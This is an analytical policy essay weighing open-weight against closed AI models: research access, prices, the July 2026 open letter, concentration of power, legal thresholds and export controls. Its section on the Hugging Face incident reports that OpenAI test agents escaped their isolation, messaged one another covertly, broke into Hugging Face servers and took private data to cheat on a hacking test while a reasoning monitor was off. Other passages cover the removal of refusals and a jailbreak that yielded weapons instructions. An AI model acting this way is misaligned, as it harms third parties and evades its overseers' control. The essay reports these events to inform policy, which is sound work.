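Open models make it easier to remove watermarks, because a company hosting a model could refuse to do it. But the models that can remove them are small and have been public for years, so a new release would add almost nothing. There is also little evidence about how often people who spread fakes remove watermarks, and they have no reason to if the platform doesn't check for them. In the Grok episode, a watermark would not have helped much, because everyone could see that Grok had made the images.

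## Benefits of open release and dangers of closed systems

Harris's fourth premise is that the benefits of open release do not outweigh the harm it adds. A fair test must likewise count only the benefits that a new release adds, leaving out any that people could get from a closed model or an existing open one. Summarising documents therefore counts for little, since closed services do it well, while research that requires the weights counts in full.

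### Research that needs the weights

Researchers cannot do many safety experiments through a company's interface. To find out how easily someone could remove a model's safeguards, they have to fine-tune it in harmful ways, and a closed developer would normally block this. To study a model's inner workings, they need to see the numbers it computes as it processes text. Much of the evidence that open models have weak safeguards comes from such experiments, including the attacks by Hossain and colleagues on 21 open-weight models.

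Closed developers could provide some of this benefit by giving trusted outsiders deeper access, but so far they have mostly set the terms themselves. METR, for instance, reviewed OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss under a nondisclosure agreement. Older open models are also good enough for many experiments, so each new release adds less to research than the first ones did, except in studies of behaviour that appears only in more capable models.

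Open weights also make experiments easier to repeat. A scientist who studies a hosted model depends on the company to keep that version running, and companies regularly change or retire their models. A downloaded copy stays the same. But in Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren’t Enough* (2026), the computer scientist James Landay argues that science needs truly open-source models. With only the weights, a scientist can repeat a test but can't check whether the model saw the answers during training.

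### Privacy and price

People who run a model on their own machines don't have to trust a host with their data. Some hosts promise not to keep requests, but customers can rarely check. If Anthropic is right about Moonshot, some customers who thought they were using Kimi were sending their data to Claude.

Open models can also be much cheaper. Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?* reports that Revolut, a European online bank, cut its coding costs by 90% when it moved 2,000 engineers from Claude and OpenAI's Codex to Chinese open-weight models. The figure comes from Revolut and doesn't measure whether the code was as good. In a Capgemini survey, nearly six in ten senior executives at large companies planned to use more open-weight models over the next year.

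Openness helps keep prices low. Any hosting company can offer the same open model, so none can charge much more than its rivals. Customers of closed models also benefit if developers cut prices to keep them.

### How OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing website. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the break-in mainly to an internal research model that the company never meant to release. OpenAI was using ExploitGym to measure the model's hacking ability, without the full safeguards used on its public products.

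The agents were supposed to work separately and without the internet. They found flaws in a service that supplied them with software, used it to get online, and left messages for one another there. Nearly all the tasks they discussed had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Some agents looked for the answers elsewhere and inferred that Hugging Face might have them. They ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained some private data. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's conclusion that the whole intrusion was an attempt to cheat on the test.

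Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several chances to prevent the breach. An OpenAI team had noticed the messages and the forbidden internet access in late May, but the people who handled a related security incident in early July did not realize they were important. OpenAI also had a system that monitors models' written reasoning, but it was not running on these tests. OpenAI says the system's current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. Hugging Face caught the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July, three days before OpenAI's alarm led to an investigation.

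According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), staff investigating the attack wanted to use language models to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. They first tried closed models, which Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, identifies as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. The log was full of real attack commands, so much of the work was blocked by the models' safeguards, which couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

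Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own computers. The team finished in hours work that would usually have taken days, and none of the passwords and keys in the log left the company. Brookings notes that the team used a version adapted by Nvidia, which could modify the Chinese model because Z.ai had published the weights.

The case shows that a developer can cause serious harm even if no outsider steals or jailbreaks its model. OpenAI had every control that Harris values in a closed system, but did not use some of the most important ones. Unused controls also failed to prevent harm in the Grok case.

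But the breach does not show that closed models are more dangerous than open ones. Developers of open models also test them privately before release, and an agent could escape from those tests too. GLM-5.3 was itself a closed model during the weeks Z.ai held it back to work on safeguards. One incident is also too little evidence to judge which companies contain their models better, particularly as other developers may have had accidents that they missed or did not disclose.

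Outsiders also had a limited view of this incident. OpenAI asked two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate, but Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI restricted them to events between 7 and 13 July. That excluded the first messages in May and the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own network. Open weights would not have solved this problem, because no developer publishes a model before testing it.

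The evidence about defence has limits too. If closed developers had let verified investigators past their safeguards, Hugging Face might not have needed an open model. Hugging Face wrote that its experience was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models. It also had skilled staff and powerful computers ready, which a small hospital would not have. Attackers were soon using GLM-5.2 too, as in the breaches Unit 42 investigated. Nobody has counted how often defenders and attackers use the model, so we can't tell from these examples who gains more from it.

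### The July letter and Amodei's answer

Technology companies signed Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated 24 July, amid reports that American officials might ban US companies from using Chinese open-weight models. In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) counted 235 signatories by early August, including Nvidia, Amazon and, after some delay, OpenAI. Anthropic did not sign. Microsoft later put the total above 270.

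The signatories argue that open weights let businesses and universities build on advanced models without training their own, and keep customers from depending on one supplier. They also think openness may make AI safer. If everyone relies on a few closed models, each is a single point of failure and may fail in ways outsiders can't detect, whereas many teams can examine an open model for faults. The signatories accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because the developer loses control of them and altered versions are hard to trace, but they want protections tied to demonstrated harms rather than a prohibition.

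Nvidia, which signed, told Axios that the risks of misuse "are not unique to open systems" (*Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*, 2026). The two statements are compatible because criminals can misuse closed models too, but only an open developer gives up the power to withdraw the model.

The letter's weakest point is its comparison with open-source software, whose users can inspect and repair the code. CBS News reports that the security company Mindgard got Moonshot's Kimi 2.6 to give instructions for making bombs and nerve agents. Mindgard told Moonshot about the fault but had received no reply. Even if Moonshot fixed it in a new version, people could keep using the old one.

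Dario Amodei replied three days after the letter that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He agreed with the signatories about access, customers' control and, for at least some uses, competition. He wrote that banning American businesses from using these models would protect Anthropic from competition but would not stop bad actors, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

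Amodei thinks open-weight models are potentially riskier than closed ones, for much the same reasons as Harris. He also disputes that openness necessarily makes safeguards easier to develop, or that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He considers the opposite at least as likely, especially in biology, and wants testing to settle the question.

The letter calls for defenders to have models as capable as those attackers use, which is not quite the claim about defenders that he rejects. Both sides could be right, because once attackers have a powerful open model, defenders may need it too, even if they might have been safer had nobody published it.

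Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, found Amodei's position ambiguous. Amodei praises open models "that don't have dangerous capabilities", but the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. If tests confirmed this, Amodei's reasoning would seem to require developers to withhold those models unless they could reduce the danger.

Amodei's greatest fear, which does not depend on whether weights are open, is that an authoritarian government could build more powerful models than America's and use them to gain permanent military superiority or repress its own people far more deeply. He adds that the most dangerous model might be one trained in secret for an army and a security service, which a rule against publishing weights would not prevent.

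### Who stands to gain

Anthropic earns its money from closed models, and customers like Revolut can replace them with open ones. According to Fierce Network's *China races ahead in open AI*, the investor and former White House adviser David Sacks accused leading closed developers of wanting the government "to eliminate their open-source competition". In Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute Europe says he thinks many of the safety concerns are genuine, but that companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI are vulnerable to cheaper rivals just as they seek money from public investors. Amodei opposes a ban but supports stricter limits on selling chips to China and action against distillation. Both measures would hinder the Chinese companies that make the strongest open models.

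The signatories have interests too. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) describes a common business strategy of making one product cheap to increase demand for another that goes with it. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, while Microsoft and Amazon rent out computers. However, Fortune (2026) points out that cheaper models could also reduce demand for chips. Nearly 200 startups wrote separately to President Trump to ask him not to cut off the open models they build their products on.

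OpenAI sells closed models, but it has also published the open-weight gpt-oss models and signed the letter. Dean Ball, its head of strategic futures, nevertheless called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist", meaning that they slow AI progress. They might do so partly because free copies reduce the income that pays for training the next model. Truth on the Market replies that customers will keep paying for the best models if those are worth the price. But those sales may not cover a company's costs if an open model arrives four months later and leaves less time to recover them. People who think AI is advancing too fast would count this slowdown as a benefit.

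Artzi (2026) complains in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* that self-interest on all sides has kept the debate shallow. Self-interest does not make a claim false, but statements against the speaker's interest deserve extra weight. Examples are the signatories' concession that open weights carry distinct risks and Amodei's concession that they strengthen competition.

### A few gatekeepers

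If only closed models were available, a handful of companies would decide who could use advanced AI and for what. The World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026) says three providers account for about 88% of American businesses' use of AI through programming interfaces. Its author works for Reflection, an AI company that signed the July letter. *Media Monitor* (2026) reports that Elizabeth Seger, who led the 2023 paper on the dangers of releasing highly capable models, has since told MIT Technology Review that preventing a mass concentration of power is the clearest argument for open models. Alexander thinks open weights could determine whether people enter the age of advanced AI as "free yeomen" or "corporate serfs".

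Harris also fears that a few gatekeepers will control AI, but his solution is public infrastructure. A public body would secure the models and give people access to them without releasing the weights. The table compares this with the alternatives.

| Arrangement | Who can cut off a user | Who can watch for misuse | Can anyone withdraw a dangerous model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model from a company | The company | The company | Yes |
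| Secured public model | The public body | The public body | Yes |
| Open model on the user's own machine | Nobody | Nobody | No |

Harris's proposal would prevent companies from controlling all access while keeping the power to stop misuse. It would also suit researchers if the public body let them fine-tune the models and look inside them. But it would replace private gatekeepers with a public one, and a government could use the same records and bans against journalists or opponents. Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* sees open models as protection against this kind of interference. (The article also cites the Hugging Face case, but wrongly names Claude as the attacker.)

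Part of the danger of open weights has the same source as their main political benefit. Once the weights are released, the developer can't take the model away from a terrorist or a dissident. Public AI infrastructure could reduce the need for open models among people who trust their government, but it would help least where people have the most reason to distrust it.

Open weights also spread power less widely than they seem to. As Alexander notes, people can use a downloaded model but cannot train a better one without vast computing power. They still depend on a few companies for better models, and those companies may stop publishing them. Existing copies would remain useful but fall further behind newer models each year.

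### AI that escapes human control

OpenAI called the Hugging Face breach a "warning shot" for loss of control, in which AI systems act against people's wishes and people can't reliably stop them. Some people argue that closed models will pose this danger first because the most capable models are closed, and companies often use them internally before anyone else has access. The breach fits this argument well. A rule against publishing weights would not have prevented the breach, because OpenAI never intended to publish the model.

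Alexander adds that nobody, including the big companies, yet knows how to make advanced AI reliably do what people want, so users of open models are not undoing an existing solution. danielms (2026) makes a related case in *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, a post on the forum LessWrong. danielms is mainly concerned about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever more capable successors, and argues that current open models are not capable enough to start this process and that smaller companies lack the computing power to do it with them. The leading companies' internal models are far ahead, so danielms wants to stop development there, which would not require a ban on open weights. danielms discloses working for a company that serves open models, so this conclusion also favors the author's employer.

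The post by danielms says the gap is probably widening, whereas AISI found that it had narrowed for cyberattacks. Both may be true, because AISI compared released models and the post is about internal ones.

The opposing argument is that open weights would make a safety method discovered later unenforceable. Suppose researchers find a way to train capable agents so that they stay under control. A closed developer could apply it to its models and retire the old ones, but people with downloaded weights could ignore or undo it. To make them comply, governments would have to find the machines running these models all over the world, which might require surveillance that many people would find as frightening as the AI.

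OpenAI's response to the breach shows the control a developer gives up by releasing a model openly. The company locked away the model's weights, a step that would have been useless if others had copies. In its tests, a model could also be over 100 times less likely to compromise computer systems during ExploitGym when it ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software. Anyone who runs an open model can leave out such protections, as OpenAI did in July.

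The two arguments are mostly about different times. Closed models may reach a dangerous level first, but OpenAI expects many other models, including open ones, to match the abilities behind the breach soon. Alexander accepts that nobody can permanently control open models, and relies on closed models' six-month lead to give people time to prepare. For that to work, the companies would have to notice the danger quickly. Nearly eight weeks, almost a third of that lead, passed between the first unauthorised internet access in late May and OpenAI's alarm on 19 July.

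### When withholding a model matters most

Alexander is neutral on open weights, although he doubts they are sustainable in the long run. He argues that governments resist costly precautions but react strongly after a disaster, so campaigners should save their efforts for dangers that give no warning, such as a superintelligent AI that hides its plans until it is ready to take over. He thinks hackers and incompetent terrorists would probably cause smaller disasters first, and governments would then restrict open models.

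He admits that this approach could fail for biological attacks, which are so rare that AI might go from doubling an attacker's effectiveness to multiplying it a thousandfold before anyone tried one. A ban after the first disaster would also stop only new releases, leaving the model that caused it in circulation.

The blog post that estimated 100,000 deaths a year from open models able to help amateurs make biological weapons still concludes that releasing such models would probably do more good than harm. Its author puts the risk of an AI takeover at about 30% and thinks the models would slightly reduce it by helping safety researchers outside the big companies and making the public more aware of what AI can do.

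The post puts expected deaths from AI takeover and other causes at perhaps 20% of humanity, or about 1.6 billion people. Open models would need to lower that total by only one part in 16,000 to offset a year of the estimated deaths. But if they raised it by the same proportion, for example by helping more people build powerful AI, they would add another 100,000 expected deaths. Nobody can measure such small effects, so the conclusion depends heavily on the author's judgement about whether open models help or hurt. Someone who thinks a takeover is very unlikely would also need a much larger proportional reduction to justify the deaths.

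The author would not campaign for or against these releases. In the author's view, open release would probably become harmful once models could speed up AI research considerably, perhaps by making algorithmic progress 1.5 times as fast, or could copy themselves and keep running without human help. The risk would also rise sharply if models could accelerate the development of new biological weapons. On this view, Harris's fourth premise is false for models that can only help amateurs and probably true for those more capable ones. Even for less capable models, the case for release would be weaker if closed developers gave outside safety researchers better access to their models.

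## Whether open release should be a separate legal category

Even if openly releasing the most capable models does more harm than good, open release may not need its own legal category. Harris began his research in 2023 by looking for rules that would apply only to open-weight models, but came to see "very little need" for them.

Most of his proposals therefore cover open and closed models alike. Developers would have to register every model above a certain threshold, including models they had already released. Before releasing a new one, they would have to assess its risks, submit to an independent audit and give vetted researchers access. A regulator could block the release, and could revoke the licence of a developer that repeatedly failed to comply. Developers would be liable for harm from "reasonably foreseeable misuse", and websites and cloud companies that distribute or host models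 would share liability.

His pause is different because it applies only to open releases. It would last until developers had met his other requirements and had made safety features so durable that removing them cost about as much as training a similar model. No current open model is close to that level of durability. Anthropic removed the refusals from GLM-5.3-Flash for about $4,400, a tiny fraction of what such a model costs to train. In practice, the pause would ban open releases until somebody invented much better safeguards.

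### How far his thresholds would reach

Harris lists several criteria, any one of which would put a model in his higher-risk group, and he expected a standards body to adjust them over time. Two are easy to apply: more than 10 billion weights, and a training cost of more than $100,000. Engineers estimate the computation that training takes with a rule of thumb:

operations ≈ 6 × weights × training tokens

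The rough cost estimates below assume that one processor does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $3.75 an hour, in line with the price Tom's Hardware gave for H200s.

| Model | Weights | Training tokens | Operations | Cost | Threshold crossed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Deep Ignorance* research model | 6.9 billion | 550 billion | 2 × 10²² | $60,000 | Neither |
| Llama 3, small version | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 7 × 10²³ | $1.9 million | Cost |
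| DeepSeek V3 | 671 billion, of which 37 billion work on each token | 14.8 trillion | 3 × 10²⁴ | $8.6 million | Both |

The two thresholds would exempt some academic experiments but cover almost every language model that businesses use, including one that runs on a laptop. An amateur who spends $50 fine-tuning the smaller gpt-oss model would also have to register the result, because its weights, about 21 billion of them, put it above the size limit. Özcan and colleagues counted more than 200,000 text-generation models on Hugging Face in 2025, so the register could become very long.

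The criteria also set inconsistent thresholds. Another is 10²⁶ training operations, about 2,600 times as many as $100,000 would buy at the prices above. Because meeting one criterion is enough, the lowest threshold determines what is covered.

Size and cost are poor guides to danger. Z.ai greatly improved GLM-5.3's hacking ability through further training alone. Harris's list also includes performance on tests of risk, which would have shown the change.

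### Lighter rules for open models

The European Union exempts some open models from some rules, despite Harris's advice to refuse exemptions. Its AI Act normally requires the developer of a general-purpose model to write technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model. It excuses developers from this requirement if they publish the weights, with information about the model's architecture and use, under a free and open-source licence. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The European Commission's guidelines do not accept licences that restrict companies with many users, so Llama 2's licence would not have qualified.

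The exemption does not cover models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk, which it presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers of these models must test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from attackers, whether or not they publish the weights. The exemption exists because an open release already gives outsiders much of what the documentation would tell them. That reason does not extend to these duties, because the information does not make a dangerous model safer.

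The cut-off is harder to defend. DeepSeek V3 used about a third of the cut-off amount of computation, on the estimate above. DeepSeek's R1, which caught up with leading closed models in early 2025, started from V3 and would also have stayed below the cut-off. The Commission can designate a smaller model as a systemic risk, but it has to notice the danger first.

A voluntary code of practice explains how developers can comply with the Act. Özcan and colleagues report that the code describes misuse as hard to monitor after an open release. Developers who follow the code should concentrate on safeguards before release, clear documentation, and warnings to companies that build on the model.

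An American bill follows the same logic as the European exemption. LegisLetter's *H.R. 8094* (2026) explains that the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act would require developers to disclose information about their models but would exempt fully open-source ones. If "fully" means that the training data is public too, OLMo would qualify and DeepSeek R1 would not. That exemption would be sensible because developers that already publish everything have little left to disclose.

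### Monitor first

The US government considered restrictions in 2024 and decided to wait. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It recommended that the government collect evidence, evaluate it against thresholds set in advance, and keep the option of limiting access to future models. One indicator it proposed tracking was how far open models lag behind closed ones.

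NTIA admitted that evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might arrive only after someone had released a model with the dangerous ability.

The plan to wait for evidence also needs a capable monitor, and it is much weaker if nobody publishes the evidence. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) says that CAISI, which tested the Chinese models for hacking and has since changed its name to CAISSI, had no permanent leader by November and had stopped publishing its research. The Associated Press put its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

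### What Washington did in 2026

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order under which the government asks companies to show it powerful new models before release, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Three people familiar with the resulting test framework said it would not apply to open-weight models, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). Sources for The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026) agreed but thought officials might add open-weight models later. Outsiders could not check either account because the White House had still not published the framework in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

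Dahlkamp and his co-authors noted on 5 August that open models did not yet match the best American ones. This is a fair reason to test closed models first, but not a lasting reason to exempt open ones. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 twenty days later. Testing before release also matters more for open models because nobody can recall them.

Including open models would have had little effect on Chinese developers, who have no obvious reason to join a voluntary American scheme. The US government can test their models without their help once the weights are public, but by then attackers can download them too.

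Congress has considered treating open models differently by country of origin. The Open-Source AI Leadership Act would have the Commerce Department promote American open models and publish assessments of those from foreign adversaries. The assessments would cover data security, censorship, safeguards against misuse and help with weapons, according to the office of Rep. Gabe Evans (2026), in *Rep. Gabe Evans’ Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee*. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times accused the bill's supporters of a double standard in *Geopolitics can’t give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks*. The newspaper is hardly neutral, but its criticism is fair on misuse, because an attacker can strip the refusals from an American model as easily as from a Chinese one, and the sponsor's summary mentions no similar risk assessment for American models. Country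 of origin is more relevant to censorship and to where customers' data goes.

The FRONTIER Act would instead base duties on what a system can do. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that developers of the most capable models would have to publish plans for managing severe risks, report safety incidents and accept reviews by independent organisations.

| Measure | Treatment of open models | Latest known status |
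|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Excused from some documentation unless they pose systemic risk | Duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025 |
| White House testing framework | Reportedly left out | Finished in August 2026 but still unpublished in September |
| AI Foundation Model Transparency Act | Exempt from disclosure if fully open source | Sent to a House committee in March 2026 |
| Open-Source AI Leadership Act | American models promoted, foreign adversaries' models assessed for risk | Passed a House subcommittee on 1 September 2026 |
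| FRONTIER Act | Duties depend on what the system can do | Introduced in July 2026, with a hearing hoped for in November |

The three bills lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends in January 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November and seem eager to act on AI, but that it's unclear how.

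### Duties that an open developer cannot meet

A law can impose the same requirements on every developer and still rule out open release. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, became the best-known example. It covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent disasters, such as mass deaths or at least $500 million of damage, and be able to shut their models down completely.

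No developer can shut down copies of a model that other people have downloaded. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist and startup founder, warned that the bill's shutdown requirement would devastate open-source development. Wiener amended the requirement to cover only copies under the developer's control.

The amendment removed both the hidden ban on open release and the protection. A closed developer would have had to maintain a shutdown system, but an open developer could have met the same duty by switching off its own machines, even if everyone else's copies kept running. Any shutdown duty must either cover copies that other people hold, which prohibits open release, or exclude them, which does nothing about the copies that make open release risky.

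The duty of reasonable care would have been harder on open developers. It would have covered altered versions of their models unless someone else had spent at least $10 million on fine-tuning, which would have made that person responsible. The original developer would still have been responsible for an altered model that cost $4,400 to make. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024 for a different reason. He objected that it singled out models by size and cost, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. SB 53, which California passed a year later, requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but has no shutdown requirement.

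Opponents of shutdown duties reasonably object that if lawmakers want to ban some open releases, they should do so openly and show that the added risk justifies it. A shutdown duty bans them indirectly and without that justification, and it can prohibit harmless models along with dangerous ones. If the threshold is as low as Harris's, the burden also falls mainly on universities and small companies.

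The opposing argument is that developers who choose a form of release that makes a safety duty impossible to meet should not be excused from that duty. If a regulator has good reason to require that dangerous models can be withdrawn, then a model that nobody can withdraw is more dangerous, and the requirement's unequal effect on open and closed releases reflects a real difference between them. Like the case for putting the burden of proof on developers, this argument is much stronger for a model that could help start an epidemic than for one that could only help with fraud.

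Neutral rules can also favour open developers. A duty to report known misuse demands more of a company that keeps logs of millions of customers than of a developer that never sees what people do with its model. Because open developers see less of the misuse, their models will appear safer the more a law relies on incident reports.

Harris also favours liability, which avoids an outright ban and makes developers pay more if their models do more harm. But a victim would have to show which model an attacker had used, which is hard if the model ran on a private machine. Few developers could pay for the damage caused by a pandemic, and an American court would struggle to collect from a company in Beijing.

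### The same test for every model

A rule can avoid some of these problems by limiting the risk that remains after all the safeguards, whatever form they take. Let *h* be the number of successful attacks a year that a model would add if nothing restrained its users, *s* the share that safeguards prevent, and *L* the most that the law allows. A developer may release the model if:

*h* × (1 − *s*) ≤ *L*

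Suppose, with invented numbers, that *L* is 10. A host whose controls prevent 60% of the attacks could release a model with an *h* of up to 25. If an open model's refusals prevent only 10%, its developer could release a model with an *h* of up to about 11. The same rule would hold open models to a lower level of ability. It would also set a lower limit for a closed developer that neglected its controls, as xAI did with Grok. An open developer could raise its limit to 20 by filtering the training data well enough to prevent half of the attacks.

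This seems fairer than a shutdown duty, and it gives every developer a reason to improve its safeguards. But the risk is hard to measure. Testers can count the exploits a model writes, but nobody can reliably predict from that count how many attacks would follow, and a closed model's safeguards may work much better in a test than against a patient spy. A regulator would have to set pass marks by judgement, probably with a stricter one for open models. The law would then treat open release as one factor in a model's risk, without giving it separate rules.

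The regulator would also have to choose a baseline for *h*, since a model adds little if an equally capable open one already exists.

### Releases from abroad

None of these rules can stop a foreign developer that has no business in the country. American law can most easily reach companies that host or use Chinese models, and officials have been cautious even with them. *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, a Reuters report in Hindustan Times, describes a plan to make companies publish which Chinese models they use. Airbnb, for example, uses Alibaba's Qwen in customer service. The plan might reduce dependence on Chinese suppliers, but it would do nothing about criminals, who would not disclose their use.

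In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that export controls, which require a licence to send certain goods or technology abroad, can still help if governments apply them at the right points. In January 2025 the Biden administration announced controls on the weights of the most powerful closed models but left out published ones, since a licence is pointless for something anyone can download. The Trump administration dropped the rule that May.

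Khawam describes a later attempt to control a closed model. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to let any foreigner use Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers worldwide. The episode shows that a government can stop access to a hosted model within days, though with serious disruption to its users. The order would not have stopped access if Anthropic had already published the weights.

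Chip controls take effect much earlier, before a foreign company can train a model. Lau and colleagues report that members of both parties pushed in November for stricter chip controls in the annual defence bill. But Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that a shortage of chips makes it hard for Chinese companies to serve their users while training new models. Publishing the weights lets other companies serve those users. Tighter controls could therefore weaken Chinese models and give their developers another reason to release them openly.

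Webster has no doubt that the Chinese government could stop the release of open models, and infers that it did not consider GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 or DeepSeek V4 an unacceptable risk. Open models have brought Chinese companies prestige and foreign users. China's 2023 rules on generative AI apply to open and closed models, but Özcan and colleagues say the rules deal mainly with content, intellectual property and users' rights. Lee and Hedlin, in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, report that the internet regulator has since demanded safety tests, traceable models and protection against loss of control. They add that several agencies share the work and that China has no specialised testing body like CAISSI.

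Webster disagrees with observers who expect the Communist Party to close the ecosystem once dissidents start using open models. He thinks this unlikely because the state already monitors the platforms where dissidents would have to reach people. He considers cyberattacks on Chinese interests a more plausible reason for closing it. Eight days after his article, Z.ai released GLM-5.3, which has far better hacking abilities than the models he discussed, and the government did not prevent the release.

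While Chinese releases continue, an American ban on open models would hurt American developers and leave attackers with nearly the same choice of models. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, wants the United States to develop safer open-weight models of its own. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* suggests letting leading companies cooperate on security without breaking competition law if they publish open models on a regular schedule, after independent risk evaluations. Both ideas could help businesses that want a reliable model, but they would do little to stop an attacker, who can pick the least safe model available.

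### Between open and closed

A developer that finds a model too risky to publish has options other than withholding it permanently. Tse and colleagues sort models into three zones. In the green zone, the risk remains acceptable even after someone has maliciously altered the model, so the developer can publish the weights. In the yellow zone, the developer restricts access or releases the model in stages. In the red zone, the developer suspends the release.

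Z.ai's brief delay of GLM-5.3 is the framework's example of a staged release. But Z.ai then released the full weights, so the delay could only help with dangers that people dealt with in those few days. A regulator could make the stages depend on results, for instance by allowing the next step only after outside testers had repeated the developer's tests.

A developer could also give the weights only to approved users, such as universities and security companies. This preserves most of the research benefits, but every additional copy makes a leak more likely, and the weights of Meta's first LLaMA leaked after Meta shared them this way. Letting researchers fine-tune and examine the model on the developer's machines would be safer, though the developer could then decide what they were allowed to study.

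Tse and colleagues recommend that developers attack their own models before releasing the weights, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and that these attacks include fine-tuning, direct edits to the weights and other tampering. They want much more thorough checks for a model that surpasses the best closed models than for one well behind them. They also want developers to repeat the relevant tests when they change the training, the tools or the form of release. Under this rule, Z.ai could not have relied on its GLM-5.2 tests for GLM-5.3, which it made by retraining the same base model.

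The framework is voluntary, sets no numerical limits and leaves the decision to the developer, which may have a commercial reason to give a green rating. A law could fix the last two problems by publishing numerical limits and giving the decision to someone else, but only for developers within its reach.

If a model is found to belong in the red zone only after its release, Tse and colleagues leave the response to everyone else. Harris's proposals for social networks and for companies that make DNA to order could still help, because they do not depend on anyone controlling the weights.
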